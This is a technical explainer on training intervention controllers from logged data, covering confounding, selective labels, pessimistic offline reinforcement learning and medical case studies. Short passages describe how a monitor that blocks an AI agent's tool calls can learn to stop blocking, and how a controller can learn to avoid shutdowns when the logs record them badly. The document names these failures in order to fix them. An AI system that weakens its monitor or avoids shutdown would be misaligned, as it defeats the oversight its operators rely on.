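Staff can also make a danger hard to see in the records by intervening almost every time it arises. At the running example's 100 severe points, harm follows 40% of the time without intervention and 10% with it. Suppose severity is fully recorded and staff intervened in 97 of the 100. The chance that all three remaining cases end without harm is 0.6³, or about 22%. If that happens, the log shows no harm in those three cases and about 10% in the rest, so intervening appears to cause harm in the most dangerous situation in the data.

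A risk model that ignores whether there was an intervention fails more predictably. In its training data, severe points have only about 11 harms per 100, because nearly all of them received an intervention. Suspicious points that received none have a harm rate of 10%, so the model would rank the two kinds as about equally risky.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which this happened. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One of the systems tested learned a readable rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.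 If a system had used the rule to send these patients home, they would have lost the intensive care that lowered their risk.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team chose logistic regression anyway. Both kinds of model had wrongly learned to treat patients with asthma as safe, but in the logistic regression the researchers could see the weight responsible and change it. They could have corrected the networks for asthma too, but they couldn't find out which other groups the networks wrongly treated as safe.

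Caruana and colleagues trained a newer readable model on 9,847 patients from the project, and asthma again appeared to lower risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, and the researchers suspect the same cause. They suggest deleting such a term from the model or redrawing it by hand so that it raises the risk. But deleting the asthma term only makes asthma neutral, and the log can't show how much asthma should raise the risk, so that number has to come from doctors or other data.

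To find such cases, a developer can count how often staff left each kind of situation alone. If three untouched cases all ended without harm, the true harm rate could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence. A developer would need six untouched cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm if the true rate is 40%, and 29 if it is 10%. The developer can also show staff every factor that lowers the predicted risk and ask whether it is actually safe or only looks safe because staff treat those cases well.

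Another possible remedy is to treat agreement among staff as evidence. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding cases to the training data on the assumption that consistent human decisions are correct. For the severe points, the fact that staff intervened 97 times out of 100 would then count as a sign of danger. This protects against the asthma error, but it would also preserve any intervention that staff make out of habit.

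### Outcomes that are missing, late or visible only after one action

Staff decisions can also determine which outcomes the records contain. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates this with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would miss the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so the records lack this outcome for everyone kept in jail.

A monitor that blocks an AI agent's tool calls produces the same gap, because nobody sees what a blocked call would have done. If the developer labels a call as dangerous only when harm followed, every successful block goes into the log as a false alarm, and a controller trained on those labels learns to stop blocking.

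Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which starts with the most lenient judges because their caseloads contain the most observed outcomes. The model under test picks more defendants to detain from those caseloads, until it has detained as many as a stricter judge would. Comparing the remaining failures with the stricter judge's shows whether the model chose better. As with the two shifts, cases must reach the judges more or less at random. The method also assumes that detention makes a missed hearing impossible. An intervention at a suspicious point prevents only 60% of harms, so anyone adapting the method has to get that figure from another source.

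Unequal follow-up is less obvious. People usually watch a case closely after an intervention and record any harm, but they may not be watching if nobody intervened. Suppose that, at suspicious points, the log contains all the harms that follow an intervention but only a share $q$ of those that follow inaction. The apparent benefit of intervening is then $10q - 4$ units, which is below the true cost of 2 units when $q$ is under 60%. If the log contains only a share $q$ of the harms after both actions, the apparent benefit is $6q$ units, and the decision changes only when $q$ is below a third.

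In the stroke registry, about 4,900 of some 49,800 patients admitted after April 2018 had no disability score at three months, and their strokes had been clearly more severe on arrival than the other patients' (an average of 6.8 against 4.0 on the standard scale). A log that leaves these patients out misses much of the harm. A severity score taken after 24 hours was missing in about 80% of records, and the standard reward in Rhee's study counted each missing value as zero.

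Late outcomes make recent cases look safe if the code treats "nothing recorded yet" as "no harm". When Rhee extracted the data in March 2026, a one-year score existed for 97% of the patients admitted from 2018 to 2023, for 72% of those from 2024 and for 5% of those from 2025. Rhee left out the last two years. The equivalent for a controller is to discard cases more recent than the longest usual delay before harm appears.

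Missing inputs can carry information too. Caruana and colleagues found that pneumonia patients had a lower predicted risk when a certain blood test was missing, probably because doctors don't order it for people who look healthy. The missing value reflects a human judgement, so a controller that relies on it will go wrong on cases that nobody has looked at first.

### Actions that staff never took

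Poor coverage is easy to overlook when the log is large. Where staff seldom intervened, the log contains little evidence about intervening.

The effective sample size measures this. To estimate from the log how a new policy would have done, an evaluator can weight each case by how much likelier its recorded actions are under the new policy than under the logging policy. If the weights are $w_i$, the reweighted log carries as much information as

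$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally weighted cases. Suppose staff intervened on 2% of the 1,900 suspicious points, which is 38 cases, and the new policy would always intervene. Each of the 38 gets a weight of 50 and all the others get zero, so the effective sample size is 38. At a harm rate of 4%, the estimate rests on one or two harms.

Weights multiply over successive decisions. If the policy intervenes twice in a row where staff intervened 2% of the time at each decision, the weight is 2,500, and only one case in 2,500 followed the policy to the end. Training algorithms handle such sparse evidence differently, and some deliberately lower their value estimates where it is sparse, so a developer should know how many cases followed the policy before choosing an algorithm.

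### The stroke registry study

Rhee tests whether standard methods would catch these faults. The registry covers 129,033 admissions to 20 hospitals. Rhee kept the 44,894 patients who had complete records and were admitted after treatment guidelines changed in 2018. The policies were trained to choose among six combinations of blood-thinning drugs and statins at two points, early in the hospital stay and at discharge. The reward was based on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), with an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery.

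Five families of algorithm showed no improvement over the doctors in a first comparison that used a shared reward. Rhee then ran the main tests with one of them, conservative Q-learning. Rhee scored the learned policy with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model on the log to predict how much reward a fixed policy would earn.

To check whether an apparent gain would remain after adjusting for how sick the patients had been, Rhee trained another model to predict each patient's disability from 743 facts known independently of treatment. The model explained 70% of the variation in disability. The adjusted reward is the gap between predicted and actual disability, so a treatment no longer scores worse just because the patient had a severe stroke.

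| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
| The same, plus a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| Disability at three months, adjusted | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 |
| Disability and early deterioration, both adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 |
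| Disability at one year, adjusted | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

One point on the disability scale equals 0.167 in these units, so even the gain of 0.0101 is only 0.06 of a point. It was still highly significant (p = 0.0002), and a hospital could easily have taken it as proof that the policy beats its doctors, but no significant gain remained after adjustment.

Rhee's explanation is that the unadjusted reward mixes the patient's initial severity with the effect of treatment, so the policy gets credit for severity. This can't fully explain the change, because subtracting a prediction made from baseline facts lowers a given patient's score equally under every policy. With exact estimates, the difference between any two fixed policies would stay the same. Several things could explain why it changed. The prediction used 743 facts and the policy only 421, so the adjustment may have removed real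 confounding by facts that the policy could not use. The policy may also have changed along with the reward. The adjusted three-month reward leaves out the separate terms for death and recovery. The evaluation may also be unstable. When Rhee adjusted the disability score but not the early deterioration penalty, the estimate went to −0.0065, significantly worse than the doctors.

Whichever of these explanations is right, an estimate that changes this much under such an adjustment can't support a claim of improvement. Over-adjustment is unlikely to explain the fall. When Rhee added treatment effects of known size to synthetic outcomes, the procedure removed about a quarter of them, whereas the first estimate in the table fell by half.

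Simpler methods supported the same conclusion. Rhee fitted one outcome model to patients who received statins and another to patients who did not, and compared their predictions. This adjustment reduced the apparent benefit of statins by 75%, and by 90% among patients for whom either choice was realistically possible. Doctors prescribed statins to 90% of patients, and only 22% of patients were in this group, with an estimated probability of a prescription between 10% and 90%. A direct analysis of repeat strokes found no significant reduction in ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blocked vessel) from any of the treatments compared.

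The effective sample size was 93.6, out of 44,894 patients. That is 0.21% of the log, well below Rhee's minimum of 10%, and too small for estimates based on reweighting. The learned policy recommended anticoagulants without a statin far more often than doctors did, who gave that treatment to only 2.5% of patients. The largest weight was about 10¹⁵. Each patient had two decisions, so a weight that large implies that the model of the doctors' behaviour assigned a probability of around one in 30 million to each treatment the doctors actually chose for that patient. A sample of 44,894 patients is too small to estimate such a probability, so the low effective sample size is probably due in part to a poor model of the doctors. A developer who finds weights like these should check that model first.

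Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the weights, but it has to extrapolate where no patient received the recommended treatment. Rhee calls it only the least problematic option. The learned policy's own value estimates were even worse, at 5 to 131 times the fitted ones. None of the three widely cited medical studies that Rhee reviewed, including the AI Clinician, reported a fitted estimate.

The lack of improvement does not show that learning from logs can't work. Over 80% of the patients with atrial fibrillation already received anticoagulants, as guidelines recommend, which left little to improve. Nearly all the recorded facts were the same at both decision points, so planning ahead could add almost nothing. Rhee, who works for a medical AI company, developed the tests on this one registry, and nobody has yet validated them on another.

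### How much hidden confounding it would take

When staff may have acted on something unrecorded and there is no natural experiment, a developer can at least ask how strong the hidden influence would have to be to change the decision. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) describes this sensitivity analysis as computing a policy's value under the worst-case confounding within a chosen set.

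Rhee used the E-value, the strength of association that a hidden factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Rhee computed it from the ratio of the estimate to its standard error, so a bigger dataset would raise it even if the confounding stayed the same. The stroke policy's best result had an E-value of 18.4, which looks very robust, but the value ranges from 18 to 302 depending on how many of the 15 test splits count as independent.

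Kallus and Zhou limit the hidden influence directly. Let $e$ be the probability of the action that a case received, given what the log records, and let $e^*$ be its true probability given also the outcome that the action would lead to. They assume that the odds differ by at most a factor Γ:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{e^*/(1-e^*)}{e/(1-e)} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. In the table of mild and serious cases, staff intervened on half of all suspicious points, but on 80% of those that would end in harm despite an intervention. The odds of intervention are 4 to 1 for those points and 1 to 1 overall, so Γ is 4.

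Each case has a nominal weight of $1/e$, which Γ widens to a range from $1+(1/e-1)/\Gamma$ to $1+\Gamma(1/e-1)$. For each candidate policy, the method finds the weights within these ranges that make the policy look worst compared with a baseline policy, then chooses the candidate whose worst case is best. If the baseline is itself a candidate, its worst case is zero, so the method chooses a different policy only if that policy improves on the baseline under every form of confounding that Γ allows.

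That makes the choice of baseline decisive. For the suspicious points as logged, with 5.2% harm without intervention and 6.4% with it, the ranges and results are as follows (each intervention costs 2 units):

| Γ | Possible intervention benefit | Choice if the baseline is "never intervene" | Choice if the baseline is "always intervene" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | Never | Never |
| 1.5 | −5.8 to +3.2 | Never | Always |
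| 2 | −9.4 to +6.6 | Never | Always |
| 4 | −20.1 to +16.3 | Never | Always |

Once Γ exceeds about 1.34, the method returns whichever baseline it started from, so the log no longer affects the result and whoever picked the baseline has determined it.

Rare interventions make this worse. If staff intervened in 2% of cases, the nominal weight of an intervention is 50, and at Γ = 1.5 it may lie between 34 and 75. The weight of a case left alone stays close to 1.02. Almost all the uncertainty is therefore about the intervention, so a method that starts from "do nothing" needs very strong evidence to intervene.

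Kallus and Zhou saw this in their experiment. They trained policies on 48,458 women from the hormone therapy observational study and tested them on 13,594 women from the randomised trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial benefit of treatment that they could adjust. With a moderate benefit, policies that ignored hidden confounding did harm, while the robust policy beat the baseline of treating nobody. With a small benefit, the robust policy treated almost no one and avoided harm. But when treatment was good for nearly everyone, the robust policy treated too few women and did worse than the ordinary methods.

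In medicine, "treat nobody" is often a reasonable baseline, because a new drug may be toxic and doctors want strong evidence before prescribing it. But for a controller that replaces watchful staff, doing nothing is a large change from current practice. The method works with any baseline that depends only on recorded facts, such as a written guideline, so it can't reproduce the decisions of staff who also use unrecorded facts. In the example, staff who choose the serious cases have 5.8% harm, while intervening at random on half of the suspicious points, the same intervention rate, gives 7%. A controller guaranteed to beat a baseline that imitates the staff from the records could therefore still do worse than the staff themselves.

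To choose Γ, Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded fact in turn and measuring how far the odds of treatment shift. In the hormone data, most facts other than age shifted the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. They then trained policies at several values of Γ and calculated how each would perform if the real confounding were weaker or stronger than assumed. A policy trained at Γ = 1.14 stayed safe up to 1.2 and lost little if confounding was weaker. This way of choosing Γ works only if no unrecorded fact shifts the odds more than the recorded ones do. Severity in the worked example has a Γ of 4, and staff often rely most on things they can see that aren't in the log.

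A developer can run the analysis twice, starting once from "never intervene" and once from "always intervene". If both runs reach the same choice, the log supports that choice at that Γ. If the choices differ, the case needs new evidence or a human decision.

### Checks to run before training

| Possible fault | Check | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Ask staff what they looked at before acting | They name something the log lacks | Start recording it, and run the sensitivity analysis on existing records |
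| Confounding | Compare shifts or sites with different intervention rates | Harm falls as interventions rise, though treated cases look worse | Estimate the benefit from the comparison, if the case mix matches |
| Hidden danger | Count the untouched cases in each kind of situation | Fewer than 6 where harm may be 40%, or 29 where it may be 10% | Treat the risk as unknown, not low |
| Hidden danger | Show staff each factor that lowers the predicted risk | A known danger appears to protect | Set its effect from outside evidence |
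| Selective labels | Trace how each case got the label "needed intervention" | The label depends on what happened after the intervention | Relabel from what was known beforehand |
| Missing outcomes | Compare follow-up rates after each action | Cases left alone have less follow-up | Trace a sample, or recalculate with all the gaps as harms and then with none |
| Late outcomes | Plot recorded harm by month | Recent months look safer | Drop cases younger than the usual delay |
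| Untried actions | Count interventions in each kind of situation | Zero, or a handful | Collect new evidence, or leave those cases to a human |
| Thin evidence | Calculate the effective sample size of a simple candidate policy | Under 10% of the log, or a few enormous weights | Check the model of staff behaviour, then stay closer to what staff did |
| Unstable estimates | Subtract a prediction based only on baseline facts from the outcome, and estimate the same policy again | The estimated gain moves substantially | Do not rely on the gain |
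| Unknown confounders | Run the sensitivity analysis from both baselines | Each run returns its own baseline | Treat the log as undecided on those cases |

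## Training on a fixed log: how the algorithm treats rarely tried actions

Suppose staff recorded the information they acted on, no outcomes are missing, and nothing hidden distorts the comparison between actions. The training algorithm still has to estimate the value of actions with very little data. Plain algorithms tend to overrate these actions, and the usual corrections underrate them. If the rarely tried action is the intervention, the correction can teach the controller to intervene too little.

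### Why plain value learning overrates untried actions

Most of the methods here learn a Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and choosing well afterwards. A controller's reward is minus the harm and minus any charge λ, so a score of −6 is better than a score of −10. For each logged step, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

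where $r$ is the reward at that step and $s'$ is the situation that followed.

The problem comes from the maximum, which is taken over every action available in $s'$, including actions nobody took there, whose values the model can only estimate from other cases. If one of these estimates is mistakenly high enough to be the maximum, it enters the target, and the error then spreads to the values of earlier situations, as Liu explains. Researchers call this extrapolation error.

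A learner can still misjudge an action that has only a few records in the log. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) considers a single situation with several actions, where the learner picks the action with the highest average reward. Averages over few records vary the most, so the learner often picks a poor action whose few recorded rewards happened to be high.

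In the running example, suppose an intervention has no effect and staff have tried it at five suspicious points. There is a 59% chance that all five end without harm. In that case, the intervention scores −2, which is its price alone, while continuing scores −10, so the controller uses the useless intervention at every suspicious point. With ten such interventions to choose from, at least one will almost certainly have no harm in its log.

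### Pessimism and the suspicious points

Jin and colleagues' cure is to mark down each estimate by its uncertainty:

$$Q_{\text{pess}}(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is the estimate from the log, and Γ is large enough that, with high probability, no estimate is wrong by more than its Γ. The algorithm starts at the last decision point and works backwards, subtracting Γ at every step, so uncertainty about later steps also lowers the value of earlier ones. It never sets a value below that of the worst possible outcome. In the simplest case, where each pair of situation and action has its own entry, Γ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of times the pair occurs in the log. When a learner can experiment, it often adds the same quantity instead of subtracting it, which makes it more likely to choose actions it has rarely tried.

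Take the 1,900 suspicious points, and suppose staff chose at random whom to treat, so that there is no confounding. λ is 2, and the algorithm subtracts two standard errors. A harm costs 100 units and occurs with probability $p$, so the standard error over $n$ cases is $100\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If staff intervened 95 times, the scores are

- intervene: −(4 + 2) − 2 × 2.01 = −10.0
- continue: −10 − 2 × 0.71 = −11.4

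and the controller intervenes. If staff intervened only 19 times, they are

- intervene: −(4 + 2) − 2 × 4.50 = −15.0
- continue: −10 − 2 × 0.69 = −11.4

and the controller holds back. The intervention still prevents six harms per hundred cases and still costs 2 units. Only the number of records has changed. The decision flips at 53 logged interventions.

Rearranging the comparison shows that uncertainty acts as a surcharge on the price. The controller intervenes when

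$$b(s) > \lambda + k\left(\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{n_1}} - \frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{n_0}}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of standard errors subtracted, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of harm with and without intervention, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of records. With 95 interventions the surcharge is 2.6 units. With 19 it is 7.6, which makes the effective price 9.6, well above the benefit of 6. Setting λ to zero would still leave a price of 7.6, so the controller would hold back even if interventions were free.

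More data of the same kind helps here, unlike with confounding. If staff keep intervening on 1% of suspicious points, a log with about 6,900 suspicious points is enough to make the controller intervene.

The controller's choice also depends on how the penalty is calculated. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) finds that penalties based only on the number of records are overly pessimistic compared with penalties that also use how much the outcomes vary. A penalty based only on the count has to use the largest possible standard deviation, which is 50 units here. With 95 logged interventions, intervening then scores −16.3 and continuing scores −12.4, so the controller does not intervene. The log would need about 240 interventions before intervening scored higher.

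Variance-based penalties can fail because developers usually have to estimate the variance from the same few records. The scores above use the true harm rates, but in a real log with 19 interventions, there is a 46% chance that none of them ended in harm. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the intervention appears to be harmless, with no uncertainty. The useless intervention with five clean records would also pass. An exact binomial interval avoids this problem because it stays wide when there are no harms.

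### What the guarantee covers

Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a pessimistic policy $\hat{\pi}$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$2\sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

where $h$ numbers the decision points. The average follows the best policy, so only coverage of the actions that this policy would take matters. Poor records of bad actions do no damage. For one standard class of problems, Jin and colleagues also show that no method can do much better from the same log in the worst case.

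This guarantee is weak for a controller whose correct action is a rare intervention. With 19 logged interventions, the bound allows a loss of up to 18 units at each suspicious point. Not intervening loses only 4 units per point, so the algorithm stays within the bound even though it leaves all 1,900 suspicious points alone and loses 7,600 units in total. The proof also assumes that outcomes depend only on the recorded situation and the action, so it does not apply when there is confounding.

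The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives a rough formula for the number of cases a guarantee needs: a coverage factor times the complexity of the problem, divided by the square of the acceptable error. If staff intervene on 1% of relevant cases instead of 5%, the ratio behind the coverage factor rises from 20 to 100. Assuming the factor grows in proportion to that ratio, a developer would need about five times as many cases for the same accuracy. Where coverage is poor, the survey recommends delaying deployment until more data is available.

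### Conservative Q-learning

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a form of pessimism that needs no explicit confidence intervals. This is the method that Rhee used for the main tests on the stroke registry. It adds a term to the training loss, which *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives for a finite set of actions. In slightly different notation, it is

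$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\,Q(s,a)\right] + \text{Bellman error}$$

The Bellman error measures how far Q is from its targets, $\pi_\beta$ is the logging policy, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. The logarithm is large when any action has a high value, so training lowers high values. The term after it offsets this reduction for actions that staff took.

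With only two actions, the effect is easy to work out. Let $m$ be the share of cases in which staff intervened. Let $p$ be the probability of intervening that the current values imply, $e^{Q_1}/(e^{Q_0}+e^{Q_1})$, where $Q_1$ is the value of intervening and $Q_0$ the value of continuing. The slope of the added term with respect to $Q_1$ is $\alpha(p-m)$. Training therefore lowers the value of intervening whenever the controller favours it more than staff did, and raises it in the reverse case. If the Bellman error is half the mean squared error and each kind of situation has its own entries, training settles where the value of intervening is

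$$\alpha\left(\frac{p}{m} - 1\right)$$

below the plain estimate. At suspicious points, intervening is worth 4 units more than continuing after the charge. Solving for the point at which the controller switches shows that it intervenes only if α is below 0.42 when $m$ is 5%, and only if α is below 0.08 when $m$ is 1%. At α = 0.2, the controller intervenes in the better-covered log and holds back in the other, just as it did with standard errors.

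But this markdown depends only on the action's share of the records, not on their number. A log a hundred times as large with the same 1% intervention rate would produce the same controller, unless the developer lowers α as the log grows. The limits on α also depend on the units of harm. If an adverse outcome counts as 1 unit instead of 100, and λ is reduced to match, both limits fall a hundredfold, so a value of α copied from another project could easily stop the controller from making rare interventions. A neural network shares information between situations, so it won't follow these formulas exactly, but they show which settings to vary.

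### Staying close to the logging policy

Another family of methods limits how far the controller may depart from what staff did. Batch-constrained Q-learning rules out actions that staff were unlikely to take. A simple version for a controller with few actions is

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a:\;\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\ge\,\kappa} Q(s,a)$$

where κ is a cut-off chosen by the developer. The same restriction applies to the maximum in the training target, so guesses about untried actions can't enter it. If κ is 2% and staff intervened on 1% of suspicious points, the controller can't intervene there at all. In a log with a million suspicious points, staff would have intervened 10,000 times, more than enough to establish the benefit, and the rule would still exclude the intervention. A cut-off on the number of records avoids this.

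Implicit Q-learning never needs the value of an action missing from the log. Liu describes it in three steps. The algorithm first fits a value $V(s)$ for each situation by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\right|\,\left(Q(s,a)-V(s)\right)^2\right]$$

over the logged actions. At τ = 0.5, $V$ is the average value of what staff did. As τ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best action that staff took. The algorithm then fits $Q(s,a)$ to $r + \gamma V(s')$, which contains no maximum over actions. Finally, it trains the policy to imitate the logged actions, giving each a weight of $e^{(Q-V)/\eta}$, so that better actions count for more.

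Rarity affects the result at two of these steps. At τ = 0.9, if staff intervened on 5% of suspicious points, $V$ moves 32% of the way from the value of continuing to the value of intervening. If they intervened on 1%, it moves only 8%, so the values of earlier situations hardly reflect that a good intervention will be available later. In the imitation step, the odds of intervening come out as

$$\frac{m}{1-m}\; e^{(Q_1 - Q_0)/\eta}$$

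With an advantage of 4 units, the controller is more likely to intervene than not only if η is below 1.36 when $m$ is 5%, or below 0.87 when $m$ is 1%. If staff never intervened, the odds of intervening are zero whatever the value of η. The weights can become very large, so developers usually cap them, which limits how much a large advantage can make up for a small $m$.

### When continuing is the rare action

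All these methods favour whatever staff usually did, so they don't always discourage intervention. Suppose staff intervened on 1,881 of the suspicious points and left 19 alone. With two standard errors subtracted, intervening scores −6.9 and continuing scores −23.8. The subtraction now penalises continuing more than intervening, and the controller would go on intervening even if the intervention did nothing.

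The bias against rarely tried actions is useful at severe points. Suppose staff intervened at all 100 severe points, so the log has no example of continuing at one. A pessimistic algorithm then scores continuing at −100, the worst possible value. It starts from an estimate of −12 for intervening, which covers harm and the price, and subtracts two standard errors of 3 each to get −18. Intervening has the higher score, so the controller keeps doing it.

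An unconstrained learner has to estimate the harm from continuing at a severe point, but nearly all the logged cases without an intervention are routine. If the model applies their harm rate of 0.1% to a severe point, continuing scores −0.1 and intervening scores −12. The controller then continues and loses 28 units each time. A model trained on data in which harm rises from routine to suspicious points might estimate better, but the log contains no data to check that estimate against.

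| Rarely logged action | Likely error without constraints | Likely error with pessimism or a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening | Adopts a useless intervention that got lucky | Holds back where intervening would help |
| Continuing | Drops an intervention that staff always made | Keeps intervening where it is needless |

In a single log, staff may intervene on every severe point but hardly ever on suspicious ones, and a pessimistic controller would preserve both habits. A developer therefore has to compare the controller's intervention rate with the staff's separately for each kind of situation.

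### Why lowering λ may change little

Reducing λ may not fix a controller that intervenes too rarely, as the example with 19 interventions shows. Experiments in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) suggest that the problem extends well beyond the choice of λ. The researchers trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms, mostly on simulated robots. They used the true rewards and three sets of wrong ones: zero everywhere, random numbers, and the true rewards with the sign reversed.

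In a task where a robot must hop forward without falling, policies trained on wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that had generated the data. Some beat policies trained on the true reward. The policies trained on wrong rewards also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of those rewards encouraged that.

Li and colleagues explain this by showing that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the given reward under an added constraint that it never enters a situation or takes an action the data does not cover. They call this a survival instinct. The constraint made up for the missing reward in the hopping data, where a run ended when the robot fell, so the robot could stay within the data for long only by staying upright.

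The effect depends on the data and the algorithm. In a running task where every record had the same length, policies trained on wrong rewards usually did no better than the logging policy. When several policies had generated the data, the algorithms could stay within the data in many ways and needed the true reward to choose among them. On the data for a walking robot, conservative Q-learning with wrong rewards failed almost completely.

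None of these tasks had a penalty for intervening, so applying the results to controllers is an inference. But if a policy hardly responds when its reward is reversed, changing λ from 8 to 2 is unlikely to do much. Staying close to what careful staff did can help, as it did at the severe points. However, Li and colleagues warn that the data may be biased against the behaviour the user wants, in which case even the right reward won't produce it.

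In a small example, Li and colleagues found that a pessimistic algorithm treated records shorter than the full length as having the lowest return. This matters when an intervention shuts down an AI agent and the record stops there. If the training code treats the missing remainder as unknown, the algorithm will assign every shutdown the lowest return, and the controller will learn to avoid shutdowns. The developer should enter a shutdown as a known ending, with a reward that reflects what was actually lost.

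Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine test. To test a controller this way, a developer would train it three times, with the correct objective, with zero reward and with the sign of the reward reversed, and compare where the three versions intervene. If they intervene in the same places, the log is determining the decisions, and the developer needs different data or weaker pessimism rather than a different λ.

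### Learned rules that treat more often than clinicians

Controllers trained on logs do not always learn to intervene rarely. The vasopressin rule would have treated 87% of patients, while clinicians treated 31%. Kalimouttou and colleagues found that it would also have started the drug earlier, at a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock instead of 5, and when patients were receiving roughly half as much norepinephrine.

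One reason may be that the controller was not penalised for starting the drug. Another may be that the training data included many patients who received vasopressin (908 of 3,608). The article's main text mentions neither a pessimism penalty nor a behaviour constraint, so the study provides little evidence about how controllers trained with them behave.

It is unclear whether the extra treatment would help patients. The odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when clinicians' decisions matched the rule than when they didn't (95% interval 9% to 27%). But this link was weaker and no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues lowered γ to 0.95. It also lost significance when they used two-hour blocks of data and when they weighted the parts of the reward equally. A hidden factor linked to both agreement with the rule and death, with a risk ratio of about 1.46 for each,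 could explain the whole association. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care specialist Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a better test because it uses both remedies, a batch constraint and a pessimism penalty. The algorithm was trained on 29,765 hospital stays. It sorted patients into 60 states and decided each day whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. The reward depended only on whether the patient survived, so treatment again carried no penalty of its own.

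In 36 states the choice made little difference to the estimated outcome, and the policy left it to the clinicians. In 22 others the policy recommended what most clinicians already did. In the remaining two it always recommended treatment, although clinicians had treated on only 34% and 35% of patient-days. The constraints therefore did not prevent the policy from treating more often than clinicians in these two states, where treatment was well represented in the data. Even the test data contained 454 and 568 treated patient-days there, far more than the 19 interventions in the worked example.

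Lee and colleagues estimate retrospectively that the policy would cut mortality from 3.8% to 2.2% among hospital stays that passed through either state, and by half a percentage point over all stays, though the interval for the second estimate just includes zero. Without the step that leaves unimportant states to clinicians, no policy reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data, so they could not evaluate any of those policies reliably.

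### Restricting learning to well-covered regions

Penalising rare actions does not stop a controller from drifting into unfamiliar situations through a series of familiar actions. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, address this with a method called OGSRL. They first train a classifier, the "guardian", to recognise combinations of situation and action that the log covers well. A policy then learns in a model of the patient built from the log, subject to a limit on how often it may leave the covered region:

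$$\max_\pi\; V^{\pi}_{\text{reward}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{\text{outside}} \le \bar{c}$$

$V^{\pi}_{\text{outside}}$ is the expected discounted number of steps outside the region, and $\bar{c}$ is the limit. Other constraints of the same form apply to the patient's blood oxygen and urine output.

Yan and colleagues tested this on 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis, choosing doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. They also added the guardian to other methods. The intensification rate measures how often a policy stepped up treatment when a patient deteriorated. Each cell gives the figure without the guardian, then with it:

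| Method | Intensification rate | Estimated mortality | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 13%, 31% | 4.9%, 5.5% | 93, 110 |
| Variant of conservative Q-learning | 4%, 30% | 4.8%, 5.2% | 88, 108 |
| Patient model, no safety limits | 2%, 37% | none, 2.3% | 7, 112 |
| Patient model, safety limits | 50%, 45% | none, 1.4% | 8, 111 |

The last row with the guardian is the full method. Its retrospectively estimated mortality is 1.38%, compared with 6.32% for clinicians, but nobody has treated a patient with it. There are also reasons to doubt the estimate. The four policies with a guardian earn almost the same reward, yet their estimated mortality varies fourfold, and adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised both the reward and the estimated mortality. Either the reward, which is based on organ function, is a poor guide to survival, or the mortality estimates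 are unreliable.

The intensification rates are more relevant to under-intervention. The guardian raised them for three of the four methods, so keeping a policy close to the logged data doesn't necessarily make it passive. But Yan and colleagues don't report the clinicians' rate, so we can't tell whether any policy intensified treatment more or less often than the clinicians did.

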